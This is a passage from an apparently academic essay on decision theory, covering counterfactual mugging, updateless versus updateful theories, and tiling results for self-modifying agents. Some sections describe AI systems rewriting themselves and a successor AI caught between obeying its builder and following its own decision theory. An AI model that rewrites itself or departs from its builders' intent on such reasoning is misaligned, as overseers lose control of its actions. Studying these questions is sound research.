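The right choice in Bomb depends partly on what the simulated agent saw, and in Procreation on whether father and son were computing the same thing. Counterfactual mugging raises neither question, and the agent stands to lose only $100. The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. A predictor who never lies tells the agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. She can pay or refuse, and her choice has no other consequences.

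By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$10{,}000-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$100=\$4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The size of the request hardly matters to an updateless agent. She would hand over $9,999 if he asked for it, because by the prior that policy is still worth 50 cents.

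Nesov rules out the usual ways to avoid the problem. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so she could not have signed a contract that would fine her for refusing. She will never meet the predictor again. She also can't take comfort in the thought that another version of her is collecting the $10,000 in a parallel world. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, but Nesov stipulates that this coin lands tails in nearly all of them. A commenter points to an earlier version by Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

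Unlike the hitchhiker in the city, who has had her ride, this agent has received nothing and never will. By Gauthier's test she should refuse to pay, because a policy of paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had that policy.

Another commenter offers an everyday counterpart. Only two lottery tickets remain, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Two people reply that you should pay Bob back. But you might repay him because he is a friend or because you want him to do the same again. It also isn't clear that he would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. If he would have given you the winnings either way, what you would have received from a winning ticket doesn't depend on whether you repay, and the case is about fairness to Bob.

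### Where the $10,000 gets its weight

What the predictor does after heads depends on the output of the function the agent is now computing, for the input "tails, please pay $100". An agent who updates can accept this and agree that if she refuses, the predictor would have foreseen it and given her nothing after heads, but she has seen that the coin landed tails.

Let *w* be the weight she gives to heads. Compared with refusing, paying is worth

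$$w\times\$10{,}000-(1-w)\times\$100$$

which is positive if *w* is more than 1/101, or about 1%. The prior sets *w* at one half. The agent's present probabilities set it at zero, since she trusts the predictor.

The $10,000 appears in this formula only because of subjunctive dependence. If the predictor handed out the money after heads regardless of what she would do, paying would be a pure loss at any weight. But the dependence is the same whether *w* is one half or zero, so it doesn't determine which value she should use. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explicitly lists as separate assumptions that the decision affects both the heads and tails universes, and that the two universes have equal weight.

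### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in a way that separates dependence from updating. They first sort theories into evidential, causal and functional ones. A causal agent intervenes in a model of ordinary physical causes, while a functional agent intervenes in a model that also includes logical dependence. Suppose an agent and her twin run on policies compiled from the same source code. Intervening on her policy in the physical model changes only the result of her own compilation, whereas in the logical model it changes how the code compiles everywhere, including for her twin.

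They then ask separately whether the agent is updateful or updateless. This gives six theories, two of which are versions of FDT:

$$\text{Updateful FDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \text{do}(D=d),\ \text{Obs}_D=\text{obs}_D\big]$$

$$\text{Updateless FDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \text{do}(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})\big]$$

*U* is utility, *D* is the agent's act, and Obs with the subscript *D* is what she has observed by the time she acts. *D* with a tilde is her decision rule, which assigns an act to every observation. Both expectations use the logical model. Yudkowsky and Soares present the updateless version of FDT.

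In counterfactual mugging, an updateful FDT agent supposes that she pays, and therefore that the predictor foresaw it. But she also holds fixed that the coin landed tails, and after tails the prediction doesn't affect how much money she gets. She compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An updateless FDT agent supposes that her rule is to pay after tails and considers both outcomes of the coin toss. She calculates an expected gain of $4,950, so she pays.

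The table gives the verdicts of all six theories. The twin dilemma verdicts are from MacDermott and colleagues, and the mugging verdicts follow from their formulas if the predictor bases his forecast on the agent's decision rule.

| | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| **Updateful EDT** | Cooperate | Refuse |
| **Updateful CDT** | Defect | Refuse |
| **Updateful FDT** | Cooperate | Refuse |
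| **Updateless EDT** | Cooperate | Pay |
| **Updateless CDT** | Defect | Pay |
| **Updateless FDT** | Cooperate | Pay |

An agent's choice in the twin dilemma depends only on how she treats dependence, and her choice in the mugging depends only on whether she updates. An updateful FDT agent accepts everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about copies and predictors, but keeps her $100. An updateless CDT agent pays the predictor but defects against her twin. So the claim that results should be weighed by the prior is a separate premise in the case for the prior-consistency rule, and it does not follow from the claim that the outputs match.

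MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier statement of updateful FDT, though Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, may have come close. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay and followers of UDT pay, but timeless decision theory's answer is undefined if the offer comes only once.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing whole policies isn't enough to make an agent pay, because she can still condition on what she has seen when she chooses. If she has seen tails, she would rank "pay after tails" $100 below "refuse after tails".

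### When both sides of the coin pay

One variant of the case seems to show that refusing is foolish. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100. He then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always refuses is certain to gain nothing, and one who always pays is certain to gain $9,900.

This is a strong reason to pay in the variant, but it doesn't come from the prior. Suppose the agent sees heads. The $10,000 is available in the branch she is in, and whether she gets it depends on her output for the input "tails". The two requests differ only in the name of a side of the coin, so she probably answers both by the same reasoning. If *s* is the probability that her answer to one request settles her answer to the other, paying is worth *s* × $10,000 − $100, and she should pay if *s* is above 0.01. An updateful FDT agent can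 accept this without giving any weight to the branch that did not occur.

The variant becomes less symmetrical if the predictor asks for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. An agent could then more easily give different answers to the two requests, so *s* would be lower. In Nesov's original there is no request after heads, so the agent has no second answer for her first one to match, and the only remaining reason to pay comes from her prior.

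### Wanting beforehand to pay

The best-known argument for weighing by the prior is dynamic consistency. Before the toss, an agent who updates would want to be someone who pays, but after tails she wants to refuse. Such conflicts often reveal a fault. Someone who discounts the future steeply may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, and then take the $100 when the year is nearly up. Nothing she has learned in the meantime explains the change, whereas the agent in the mugging has learned how the coin landed.

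It is also unclear which earlier self she should be consistent with. If she follows EDT and hears about the game before she learns the result, she would spend up to $4,950 to bind herself to pay. If she follows CDT, she would do so only before the predictor examines her. Once he has made his forecast, binding herself can't improve it and would cost her $50 on average, so she declines even though she doesn't yet know how the coin landed. Consistency with her self at that moment would give a CDT agent no reason to pay.

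Nesov's agent had no view about the game at any of these times, because she had never heard of it. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats losses calculated from an earlier standpoint as irrelevant if the agent never occupied that standpoint. A defender of the prior can answer that the agent had probabilities before the toss, and that those probabilities made one policy best whether or not she worked it out. This is true, but if she follows that policy now, she isn't keeping to a plan she had made.

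The incentive to modify oneself doesn't justify paying in the present case either. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent may have reason to make herself updateless, but only with respect to the prior she holds when she makes the change, which reflects whatever she has learned by then. If she makes the change this morning, she will pay in every later mugging of the right kind. But if she already knows this morning that she has lost a toss, the change gives her no reason to pay for that one.

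Some philosophers deny that rationality places any basic requirements on how a person's choices fit together over time. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, sets out the case for this view, which Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. If being rational means doing what makes most sense from one's present perspective, then what one believed or wanted last week does not affect whether one is rational now. But some sequences of choices look irrational even when each choice looks fine. A person who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, and another nickel to swap back, seems to have done something silly.

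Doody takes no side on whether such norms exist, but suggests why they would seem to exist even if they didn't. In one example, a game-show contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday, changes her mind, and takes the box with the skiing holiday. Another contestant wants a ranch holiday and puts the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing that holiday. The ranch holiday turns out to be in the other box, so she takes that one. Both lose the voucher, yet only the first seems irrational. Doody thinks this is because the first contestant could have hidden her misfortune by taking the beach holiday after all, and people want to be able to tell flattering stories about themselves.

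Someone who defends acting as the prior would have planned can accept both verdicts, since the second contestant's best plan always included switching boxes if the news was bad. But if Doody's explanation is right, the feeling that we ought to stand by our earlier selves is weak evidence for a norm that would require the agent to pay.

### Caring about a branch that did not happen

Perhaps the agent should pay because she cares about what happens in the heads branch, even though it isn't real. DiGiovanni and Dai discussed this possibility in an online exchange. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world, and thinks the usual reason for acting as if one cared about unreal worlds is some norm of rationality across time. DiGiovanni sees no independent case for such norms, and so regards acting that way as pretending to have preferences one doesn't have.

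Dai finds this position puzzling. If only one world is real and you care only about that one, your later self knows more about which world it is, and so is in a strictly better position to choose. Why would your earlier self want to overrule it, when both have the same goals? Dai could understand it if your values kept changing. For example, you might believe that every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, and care at each moment only about the worlds you might still be in. Your earlier and later selves would then want different things. But Dai thinks that would be a strange way to be altruistic.

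DiGiovanni replies that what the later self has learned gives her different incentives, even if her values haven't changed. While the hitchhiker is in the desert, she is better off if the driver predicts that she will pay him, but once she reaches the cash machine, she is better off not paying.

The mugging supports DiGiovanni's reply. Before the toss, the agent would have said that if the coin landed tails, keeping the $100 would be best for her, and her later self agrees. The earlier self wants to bind the later one so that the predictor will see a payer when he looks, in case the coin lands heads, not because she distrusts the later self's judgement about tails. People have reason to overrule better-informed successors whenever somebody else rewards them for it in advance.

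Dai's puzzle is a bigger problem for someone who thinks the unreal branch matters a little. If the heads branch were real, the agent could update and still have a good reason to pay, because giving up $100 in her world would get her counterpart in another world $10,000. She would only need to care about that counterpart and accept that his payment depends on what she does. Nesov's stipulation about the coin removes this reason.

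Real copies also provide the best argument that someone who accepts dependence should stop updating. Suppose many copies of an agent can bet on the same mathematical statement, which each initially thinks is as likely to be true as false. Each has a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. A copy whose calculator shows "true" should clearly bet as if she were 99% sure.

But suppose she cares about the winnings of all the copies, and treats her choice as settling what every copy who sees "true" will do. After updating, she thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that the statement is true. She also expects 99 times as many copies to see "true" if the statement is true as if it is false. She multiplies these and bets at odds of 9,801 to 1, as though she were about 99.99% sure, because she has counted the calculator's evidence twice. If she starts from the prior and counts the copies once, she gets 99 to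 1.

So an agent who cares equally about all her copies has a reason to return to the prior when she adds up their winnings, but an agent who cares only about her own bet has no such reason, because she never multiplies by the number of copies. The mugging involves only one real agent, so there is no second set of winnings to count.

### Dai's open problems

These cases suggest that whether an agent should weigh by the prior depends partly on what she values. Dai lists a version of this first among the problems UDT leaves open. Some values are indexical, meaning they refer to the position of the person who has them, like those of the selfish copies with the button. UDT doesn't accommodate such values, though humans seem to have them, and Dai doesn't know what humans should do about it. In the exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai accepts that caring only about the actual world could be indexical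 and could lead someone to reject UDT, but doesn't find it compelling.

Several other problems on the list concern reasoning about dependence. UDT assumes that an agent can read her own source code and work out which other programs' outputs are linked to hers, which humans can't do. An account of counterpossibles is also missing, and it is unclear how an agent should be updateless about mathematics. In that setting, agents may race to commit before they have thought about what others will do.

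UDT also replaces the question of how likely an agent is to be in a given position with the question of how much she cares about each position. Dai is unsure whether this is right and, if it is, where those preferences should come from. UDT makes game theory more confusing as well.

Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, but it still seems better to Dai than any other specific theory. If Dai's future self follows something like UDT, Dai expects that self to do so because it thinks the theory is correct, not because an earlier self made a commitment. On that view, someone facing the mugger has to find the case for paying convincing at that moment.

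### Whether refusing is a way of losing

Nesov ends the post by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of "winning". Defenders of UDT and FDT often say that the right theory is the one whose followers win. DiGiovanni and a co-author argue that this standard can't decide which theory is right, because any precise account of winning already assumes an answer to how one should choose.

They grant that everyone should avoid a strategy that is certain to do worse than another, but that doesn't rule out refusing. A payer gets $10,000 after heads and loses $100 after tails, while a refuser gets nothing either way, so the refuser does better whenever the coin lands tails. The payer does better only on average over heads and tails, and the disagreement is about whether the agent should still take that average once the coin has landed tails.

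One commenter tries to show why she should pay by imagining that the predictor tells you he would have given you $10,000, but he simulated you and you refused to pay. You would certainly wish then that you were the sort of person who pays. That is true if you meet him after heads, but someone who meets him after tails has just as good a reason to wish she were the sort who refuses.

Even the average over a whole population doesn't always favour UDT. Another problem on Dai's list concerns a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If there are few enough CDT agents, the UDT agents cooperate and the CDT agents defect. With the million-dollar payoffs from the twin dilemma, a CDT agent gets $1,000 more than a UDT agent would against the same partner. Dai observes that a CDT agent has no reason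 to become more like the UDT agents, which weakens the claim that everyone should.

One participant replies that this only shows the advantage of having others think your choice is linked to theirs when it isn't. That explains the result, but the CDT agents still win.

The $4,950 figure also leaves out other beings who might respond to the agent's policy. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, Nesov's predictor. If *p* is the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability of meeting Omega, refusing is worth $10,000 × *p* and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*). Refusing is better if *p* is above about 33%.

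Others reply that a being who rewards payers is just as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. They may be right, but an updateless agent still has to estimate how common No-megas are, for the same reason that she still gives weight to the possibility of heads. An updateful agent no longer needs that estimate once she has met Omega and learned that the coin landed tails.

### Decisions that work against each other

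Demski gives a different reason for an agent to keep her decisions consistent. In nature, the parts of an agent mostly share a purpose. A heart pumps blood, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and neither works against the rest of the animal. Demski infers that good advice should not lead an agent to make decisions that work against one another.

As a first attempt to make this exact, he suggests looking at every decision-point in a problem. The agent's decisions are in conflict if some other procedure would be better as judged by the agent at one decision-point and no worse as judged at any of the others.

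In Nesov's case, this test doesn't require the agent to pay. She is asked only what to do after tails, and an agent who believes that the coin landed tails prefers to keep her money. The test still permits refusal if we also count the agent who sees heads, who has an interest but no decision to make. Paying would be $10,000 better for the agent who sees heads and $100 worse for the agent who sees tails, so neither paying nor refusing is better for both. In the variant where the predictor asks for $100 after either result, paying is $9,900 better for both, so refusing fails the test. The principle therefore supports paying only in the cases where dependence already supported it.

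Demski thinks a more flexible version may be better. The agent may be unsure what she ultimately cares about, and we can group the possible worlds by what that turns out to be. Within each group, she weighs outcomes by the prior. Across groups, the only requirement is that she not use a procedure if another would be better for some group and worse for none. If all the worlds are in one group, this is ordinary UDT, and she pays the mugger. If each world is in its own group, she may choose as an updating agent would.

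On this account, the agent's uncertainty about what she cares about may include how the coin landed. She wants good things to happen in the real world, but at the start she doesn't know which world is real. In that case, heads and tails belong to different groups, and Demski allows her to refuse to pay. He says he has not worked out the details.

This is a considerable concession from someone who otherwise argues for paying. An agent with only one purpose can still care about achieving it only in the real world. To show that she must pay, one would have to show that heads and tails belong in the same group. DiGiovanni and Dai disagreed about whether they do, and avoiding internal conflict doesn't settle that question.

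### An agent who may be the simulation

An agent can also pay without giving weight to a branch she knows is unreal, if she isn't sure which branch she is in. Suppose the predictor simulates her only if the coin lands heads, to find out whether to give her the $10,000. The simulated agent hears the same speech as the real one, including the claim that the coin landed tails. Anyone who hears it should then think it as likely that she is real and the coin landed tails as that she is simulated and it landed heads.

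If she is real, paying costs her $100. If she is simulated, paying causes the predictor to give $10,000 to the real agent. Under CDT, paying is therefore worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, provided she cares about the real agent's money as if it were her own. This equals the value calculated from the prior, but she has used only her present beliefs and the causal effects of her act. If the predictor runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, she should divide her belief equally among three positions, in one of which paying does nothing, so paying is worth $3,300.

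This agent hasn't disregarded the news about the coin, because she hasn't really learned how it landed. But this means that Nesov's predictor, who is perfectly honest, has to tell the simulated agent after heads that the coin landed tails. If his honesty extends to simulations, she can trust him and should keep her money.

Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this kind of reasoning leads followers of CDT to the prior-optimal policy. They build on a 1997 result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein for problems where every process that depends on the agent is an exact copy of her. In these problems, CDT permits every prior-optimal policy if the agent follows a rule called generalised thirding, which makes her degree of belief that she is in a given position proportional to the number of times she would expect to occupy it. A policy can include randomising, and CDT permits a policy if an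 agent who expects to follow it sees no advantage in doing anything else now. The mugging with a simulation is such a problem. By the prior, the expected gain rises steadily with the probability of paying, so CDT permits only the policy of always paying.

Most predictors don't respond to an agent as an exact copy would, so Cooper and colleagues consider functions that turn the agent's probabilities for her acts into another process's probabilities for its acts. Some of these functions are polynomials that can be written with no negative coefficients. In those cases, the other process can be treated as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent and reacting to what they do, so Piccione and Rubinstein's result carries over.

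If the function is only continuous, models with more and more simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and their prior-optimal policies approach those of the original problem. If it is differentiable, which roughly means that it has no jumps or sharp corners, the agent doesn't need explicit simulations. She instead weights each position by how strongly the process there responds to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT then permits exactly those policies at which expected utility under the prior has no upward slope in the direction of any act. Because this condition concerns only the slope at that point, even a policy that locally minimizes expected utility can satisfy it.

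The prior-optimal policy is always one of these, but it may not be the only one. In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

$$F(p)=\tfrac{1}{6}+2p^2-\tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

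Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates and 2 if both defect. Her expected utility under the prior is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)². CDT permits her three policies: cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best possible policy and is worth about 2.19; always defecting, which is worth about 2.08; and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy and is worth about 1.68. An agent who reasons this way about her position may end up with any of the three.

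The results also depend on two conditions that Cooper and colleagues show can't simply be dropped. Given their policies, the various processes must randomise independently each time they act, and their responses must not jump suddenly as the agent's policy changes. For one problem with such a jump, Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT rules out the only prior-optimal policy under every reasonable theory of where the agent is. They call a theory reasonable if it assigns some probability to her being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to her being in a position that could not occur.

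How far any of this supports weighing by the prior depends on where the agent's beliefs about her position come from. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and they judge policies by the prior. An agent who adopted the beliefs because they justify such policies would already have accepted the prior as her standard.

She might instead have independent evidence that the predictor runs simulations that feel just like her life. That would give her an excellent reason to pay, but the reason would disappear if she found out that she was real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with any process that is sure to act as she does, even if the predictor never simulates her. But, as in Bomb, the predictor may have made his forecast without simulating any experiences. If so, she knows that she is real and that the coin landed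 tails, and under CDT she keeps the $100.

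## An agent that designs its own successor

An updating agent that expects a counterfactual mugging has reason to make itself an agent that pays, provided it does so before the predictor examines it. In this literature, "Son of X" means the agent that a follower of theory X would choose to become. A common argument for the prior-consistency rule is that the son of an updating theory is updateless, so an updating agent that can rewrite itself will stop updating, while one that already follows its prior has no reason to change. On this argument, the other process computing the agent's function is its earlier self, and a stable agent always acts as that earlier self would have planned.

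The first half of this argument is too strong. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who reads an AI system's original source code and blackmails the system if he predicts from the code that it will pay. The system could rewrite itself to refuse. But under CDT, it reasons that a rewrite can't alter the original code, which is what the researcher reads, so it leaves itself unchanged, even if it could act before he gets the code. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that would recommend the rewrite, because anyone studying the original code would then foresee the rewrite and the refusal, and wouldn't make the threat. Son of CDT therefore takes account only of predictions that its parent's rewrite could still causally affect.

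The second half of the argument is that an agent following UDT would not rewrite itself. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines an opponent who says that any updating creates an incentive to become updateless. Demski replies that he knows of no theorem showing that UDT avoids rewriting itself, so its stability is only a conjecture. He suspects that the conjecture is false for an agent with a very broad prior.

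### What a tiling theorem has to show

Such a theorem is called a "tiling" result, because the agent's properties repeat from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent into moments, each making one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments with those properties trust the later ones.

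An agent can easily trust its successor if it can work out exactly what the successor will do. A realistic agent can't, because its successor will know more and will have thought for longer. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work on the problem, therefore asks for results that don't require exact prediction. It mentions one limited result, for a decision theory built on a model of agents with bounded computing power. Earlier work mostly studied agents that must prove their acts safe, and was hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid that obstacle.

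*Understanding Trust* gives several versions of the theorem that Demski had lacked. The simplest is for UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes "Policy Fairness", meaning that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour once all the rewriting is done. In the mugging, "rewrite myself now so that I pay after tails" and "leave myself alone and pay after tails" are then both worth $4,950. Every policy that involves rewriting has an equally good counterpart that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust itself at another time.

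Dai's first version of UDT chooses one act at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it is told which press it is making. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability *r*, red is worth $5 × *r* and green $10 × (1 − *r*), so it presses red whenever *r* is above two thirds. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses whole policies. The second theorem rules out such failures by assumption. The paper admits that the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good.

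The third theorem gives the agent more reasoning to do. Each rewrite may fix only one later act, and it may not trigger further rewrites. The main assumption, "Fine-Grained Fairness", is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big(U\mid \pi(o)=m\big)=\mathbb{E}_P\big(U\mid \pi(o)=\hat{m},\ \pi(o')=a\big)$$

*P* is the prior, *U* is utility and π is the agent's policy. On the left, the agent observes *o* and performs *m*, a rewrite that forces it to do *a* when it later observes *o*′. On the right, it performs *m̂*, which looks like *m* from outside but changes nothing, and it later does *a* anyway.

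The proof first replaces the value of the rewrite with the value of the pair on the right, which can't exceed the value of the best available pair of acts. Further assumptions imply that the agent expects its own later reasoning to do as well as the later half of the best pair. The agent also knows that it will follow UDT later, though it needn't know which act UDT will recommend. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary act the agent could perform now.

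This comes closer to real trust, but it assumes that the agent knows, or overestimates, how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, it can prefer a rewrite by at most ε, and under suitable conditions on how it learns, this margin averages to zero over time. The result still relies on Fine-Grained Fairness.

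Demski published another paper, *Communication & Trust*, in 2025. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, he calls it an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treats rewrites as a special class of acts that always work, while the later one gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he has since made perfecting decision theory less of a priority and now models trust between agents that do update.

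### A parent who wants a different successor

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay thinks the conjecture is probably false. A UDT agent that fixes a later act at time 0 is making a different decision from the one it would make at time 1, and the two decisions may be correlated with different things. From the standpoint of time 0, it is bad to let the later self act on correlations the earlier self doesn't share.

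The argument generalises an example from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other's side $10. None of the four observes or predicts any of the others. Alice can deploy a "defect-bot", which never pays, or an updateless agent that uses her prior and her utility function. She thinks there's a 50% chance Bob will deploy an updateless agent of his own, which would almost certainly act as hers does. But she doesn't think her choice of successor is evidence about which successor Bob chooses or what it will do.

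If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will calculate that paying is worth

$$-\$1+0.5\times\$10=\$4$$

compared with about nothing for keeping the dollar, so it will pay. Alice agrees with this calculation but doesn't want her successor to act on it. By her reckoning, Bob's side sends $10 with probability one half whichever successor she picks. She therefore expects $4 from the updateless agent and $5 from defect-bot, so she deploys defect-bot.

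Alice and her updateless successor have the same prior and want the same money, and neither has learned anything the other ignores. They disagree because the successor's decision is linked to the decision of Bob's successor, while Alice's decision about whom to deploy is not, because choosing a successor and choosing whether to pay are different computations, like different sums on the two calculators.

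In this example, "do what your prior would have planned" can mean two things. It can mean following the plan Alice made using her prior, which was to keep the dollar, or later applying UDT with the same prior, which leads the agent to pay. If Alice could deploy only the updateless agent, it would have to choose between obeying her, its builder, and following UDT, which was supposed to make it loyal to her.

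Finnveden expects the son of EDT to keep helping agents with whom its parent was correlated when the parent made the change. With three agents, the direction of influence matters too. Suppose influence runs only from Alice to Bob, from Bob to Carol and from Carol to Alice, and each person's choice raises by 0.5 the probability that the next person makes the matching choice. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which does nothing for Alice. She should instead send it to Carol, who can influence her, because this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, which makes it worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

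A parent of this kind also wants its successor to keep learning. Suppose each 0.5 stands for an even chance of complete influence or none, and Alice can pay 10 cents to find out whether Carol influences her. If she sends money only when Carol does, she spends 60 cents on average instead of $1. She still expects $1.50 from Bob, because a Bob who follows the same policy withholds his money only when Alice had no influence over him. The policy is therefore worth $0.90. The successor shouldn't take the parent's own choice into account, however, because once that choice is fixed, nobody appears to have had any influence over it.

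All this holds only if nobody predicts or observes anyone else. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could each see which successor the other had deployed, an updateless agent would be a much better choice than defect-bot.

### A human and a distant superintelligence

The commenter gives the example of a human who decides whether to program an AI to take some action. A thousand years later, the AI has become a superintelligence and uses a computer the size of Jupiter to decide whether to take that action. The commenter expects the human's decision to correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's decision to correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

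Suppose the AI will one day be able to pay $1 to send $10 to distant evolved programmers, and another $1 to send $10 to a distant superintelligence. Both can send $10 back. The table gives invented figures for how much deciding to send raises the probability, under the human's prior, that the recipient does the same.

| | Human decides now | AI decides later |
|---|---|---|
| **Send to evolved programmers** | 0.30 × $10 − $1 = $2.00 | 0.02 × $10 − $1 = −$0.80 |
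| **Send to superintelligence** | 0.02 × $10 − $1 = −$0.80 | 0.30 × $10 − $1 = $2.00 |

The human would program the AI to send money only to the evolved programmers, whereas an AI that applied UDT to the human's prior would send money only to the superintelligence. So the human would have a reason to fix the AI's action in advance even if they could give it a perfect copy of that prior and of every value that matters.

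Demski answers that a tiling result always depends on assumptions, so one should ask when a theory tiles instead of whether it does. Ruling out the counterexample seems to require assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that enforces it. Demski grants that this is a big assumption, but it is the sort he would expect to need. He cites Yudkowsky's view that the environment should respond only to an agent's policy, not to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it. Demski regards deciding early and deciding late as two rituals for the same policy, so he doesn't think the counterexample does much damage to the spirit of UDT.

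The commenter agrees that the assumption would defeat the counterexample, but wouldn't want to rely on it in practice. Demski treats it as a sanity check. If UDT fails to tile without the assumption but still picks a sensible successor, he would count that as a success, though a more general theory that tiled under weaker assumptions would be better.

Alice's case violates both fairness assumptions in *Understanding Trust*. If she installs defect-bot, her side keeps its dollar and she expects $5. If she installs the updateless agent and it decides to keep the dollar, Bob's updateless agent would almost certainly have kept its own, so she expects about $0. Her side behaves the same way in both cases, but her expected payoff differs. The counterexample is therefore consistent with the theorems, which rely on the assumptions it violates.

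*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) similarly assumes that what an agent perceives can't depend on its self-modifications. This is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

Fairness is a natural assumption when a predictor examines conduct. Nesov's predictor cares whether the agent would pay after tails, not whether she would do so because of this morning's rewrite or because of reasoning on the spot. The assumption is harder to defend when two agents merely reason alike. Bob never finds out how Alice's successor thinks, so he isn't punishing her for it. Her two ways of keeping the dollar differ in value only because they involve different decisions, which resemble different decisions elsewhere. Someone who recommends cooperating with a twin because the twin runs the same computation can't easily dismiss that difference as mere ritual.

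### Literal and logical ancestors

The prior that an agent should follow may not belong to any real earlier self. In an online discussion of UDT, one participant thinks a core idea of the theory is that you defer to your last common ancestor when you coordinate with other agents who branched off from the same past self. Another replies that UDT instead uses a "logical" ancestor. On this view, you ask what probabilities you would have if you hadn't seen the evidence, and you cooperate with the versions of yourself who saw different evidence and can ask the same question.

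The second participant gives the example of the normal distribution, or bell curve, which assumes as little as possible about a quantity beyond its average and spread. Someone who knows this has a reason to use it as a prior. A younger self who had never heard of the distribution couldn't predict what the older one would do with it, so the second participant thinks the two have nothing to coordinate. The first replies that very different versions of a person are less correlated, but still somewhat correlated.

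A literal ancestor actually existed, which is an advantage. The two presses of the red and green buttons share a past, and an agent who asks each time what her earlier self would have chosen will press green twice. But the ancestor is also a separate decision-maker. It chose at another time, with less knowledge, and as Alice's case shows, its choice may have had different correlations. An agent who defers to it may be keeping a commitment or being loyal, but she isn't making the same decision again.

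This gap disappears if the prior is a logical ancestor, because the agent reconstructs it now from her own standards of reasoning. In that sense, she and her prior are a single decision-maker. But then no earlier process computed her act, so the first step of the argument from dependence can't refer to one. The argument can then appeal only to her link with her counterfactual selves, which is still circular, because they share her calculation only if they already decide by the prior.

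Another writer suggests that an agent's instances should share a fixed definition of their values. Their decision procedures could differ, and they would coordinate as unrelated agents do. Alice and her updateless successor already fit this description, since they want the same money and disagree about how to get it. The writer admits being utterly confused about how to make the idea work.

A logical ancestor also needs a boundary between the evidence to remove and the knowledge to keep. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which this boundary depends on the predictor. The predictor tosses a biased coin, and at the start every bias is equally likely. If the coin lands on the losing side, he asks the agent for $10. Otherwise, he pays her $100 if she would have handed over the $10. Before the toss that counts, he lets her watch some practice tosses.

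If the predictor considers only what she would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, the prior-optimal policy is to pay when the probability of losing, given those tosses, is below 10/11. After 20 straight losses in practice, that probability is 21/22, so she refuses. If he instead averages over everything she might have seen, the practice tosses are irrelevant and she pays even after those 20 losses. Both answers come from the same prior, and she ignores the practice tosses only when the predictor also ignores them in his forecast.

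## Repeated mugging: paying every week for the same lost toss

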